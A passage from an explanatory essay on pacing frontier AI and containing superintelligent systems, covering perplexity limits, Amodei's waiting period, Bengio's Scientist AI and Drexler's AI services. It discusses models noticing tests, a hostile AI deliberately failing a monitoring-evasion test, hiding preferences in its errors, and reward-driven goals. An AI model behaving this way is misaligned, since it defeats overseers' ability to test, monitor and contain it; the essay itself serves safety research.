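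In the same report, scores on Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. This could mean larger models behave better. Kaplan cautioned that models are also becoming more aware of when someone is testing them, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not require giving the AI tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts the next token, with lower being better. Developers usually quote its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

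OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later OpenAI model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

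This would put the fourth condition of staged building into practice, because no developer could train the next AI until the means of controlling it existed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the proposal has no first limit or date yet. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

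Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but he objected to using pretraining loss as the limit. His main objection is that it misses everything models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Here are his figures for four OpenAI models, as IT之家 reports them:

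| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though models improved greatly.

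Kaplan also thinks developers could make the figure look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it would give no probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

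Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

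Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended. For staged building, this would turn a small planned step into a large one. They still favour the proposal, because it would gain time and later versions could improve on it.

Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including a model's abilities after all its training, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how well a model can evade monitoring. The last suits staged building best, because testing whether a model can get past particular limits comes much closer to measuring the dangerous capability than scoring how well it predicts text. But a hostile AI also has the most reason to fail this test deliberately.

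### Amodei's waiting period

Another way to separate the stages is to make developers wait between them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. The limit would bar a model with significantly greater capabilities from helping to improve later frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.

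According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt from the wait. Staged building needs such an exemption, since the new AI has to help build the next box. But developers would then be using the AI on their most sensitive work before they knew whether they could trust it. A safer rule would let the AI work on proofs immediately, because a checker can test them, but not on specifications until the wait was over.

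Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland supports the idea but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström considers this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude remain once AI's self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would total only 84 days.

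METR's recent study of Anthropic suggests how long a careful examination takes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Eleven weeks is 77 days, so a study that long would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day or 14-day one. A fixed wait would at least set a minimum time for verification, which Rodriguez says shrinks as each new model speeds up work on the next.

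### Bengio's Scientist AI

All these precautions assume that the AI might want to get out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI that doesn't want anything. He and his colleagues describe such a system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain the world and answer questions about it, without acting in it or pursuing goals. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in the same year to develop the idea.

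Scientist AI has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data and judges how probable each theory is. The other answers questions by combining all the theories' predictions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the system thinks there is an 80% chance that the grid battery loses no energy when it discharges and a 20% chance that it loses 5%. Someone asks whether a full emergency call would take the charge from 30 MWh to below 10 MWh. Only the second theory predicts that it would, so the system answers that the chance is 20%, which is far above the battery's permitted failure rate of 0.01%.

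People could use these answers to block dangerous actions by other AIs, much as Dalrymple's gatekeeper does. They could also use them in research, for example to choose the experiment that would best distinguish between two theories. Bengio and his colleagues hope that such a system could eventually help people work out whether and how to build safe superintelligent agents.

Their main argument that the system would have no hidden aims resembles the reasoning behind the unique-answer rule. Given the data and a starting probability for every theory, each question has one correct answer, which is a probability. A system that has learned to give that answer can't choose a different one for its effect on the world. But real training only approximates the correct probabilities, and nobody can check most of them independently, so an AI could still hide a preference in its errors. The argument is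 also weaker when an answer affects what it predicts, as published forecasts did in the experiment with company profits.

### Drexler's AI services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get all the benefits of general AI from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. AI research would itself become a set of services. One might propose designs, others might train or test them, and none would need long-term goals or a view of the whole.

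To build a battery controller, one service could fit equations to the charging records, another could train the network, and a third could search for the certificate. The third would receive only a formula to prove, so it might be superhuman at proofs and still have nothing to indicate that the formula described a battery.

Dalrymple's plan would produce systems similar to those in Drexler's. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether his approach would prevent AI from acting autonomously, Dalrymple said the important restriction was on generality rather than autonomy. An agent that manufactures antibodies, for example, can work by itself but does nothing else. The plans differ in how they treat the builder. Dalrymple's is general enough that it might be able to improve itself, so he wants to contain it, whereas Drexler would divide the builder into services too.

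Dividing the work is harder when the parts depend on one another. Someone designing a control system for a national grid may discover during the proof that the model needs another variable, which changes the design. People could pass such problems between the services, but they would be slow. A general AI could coordinate the work much faster, but using one would give developers the kind of system that Drexler hoped to avoid.

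### Does good research need goals?

The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against this kind of plan in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected AIs that act for themselves to beat those that only give advice, because they don't have to wait for a person. He also expected them to be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which experiments to try.

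Searching for a proof by trying every combination of intermediate theorems would take far too long, so the system has to learn from each attempt. Using the last result to choose the next attempt at a proof is already a simple form of goal-directed behaviour.

Defenders of goal-free builders can reply that this goal need not belong to the AI. An ordinary program could query a predictor for the theorem most likely to help, send the suggestion to a proof checker, record the result and repeat. People can read that program, and its only goal is to find a mathematical object. A chess program also searches very hard for a win, but it does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off.

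This is a good reply for proofs and for designs that a program can test in simulation. It becomes weaker as the search gains more ways to affect the outside world. If the program can also order laboratory equipment or hire people, the program and the predictor together are an agent, even if neither is one alone. Training can also create goals that nobody wrote into the program. If developers reward the predictor whenever the whole search succeeds, it may learn to pursue success by any available means.

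The perplexity figures give some evidence for both sides. Pachocki thinks new abilities come mainly from training a better predictor, which is encouraging for Bengio, since predicting text doesn't require a goal. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index with almost the same pretraining loss. Much of a model's problem-solving skill evidently comes from practice with rewards, which is the kind of training most likely to produce an AI that pursues rewards.

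Dalrymple expected to rely on such practice. He told the Future of Life Institute that a contained AI would probably gain more ability from working with a formal verifier than from having another language model judge its behaviour. The systems that produced the major proofs of 2026 were also general models that companies had trained to solve problems and ran as agents. Their success is strong evidence that AI can do the research, but it doesn't show that an AI without goals could do it as well.

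A goal-free builder can also be boxed. Developers who believed they had built a Scientist AI could still seal it in, check its proofs and limit its free bits. If the AI did lack goals, these precautions would slow the work somewhat and rule out some useful explanations. If it had goals after all, the developers would be no worse off than if they had boxed an ordinary AI of the same ability, provided that their confidence had not led them to build a weaker box.
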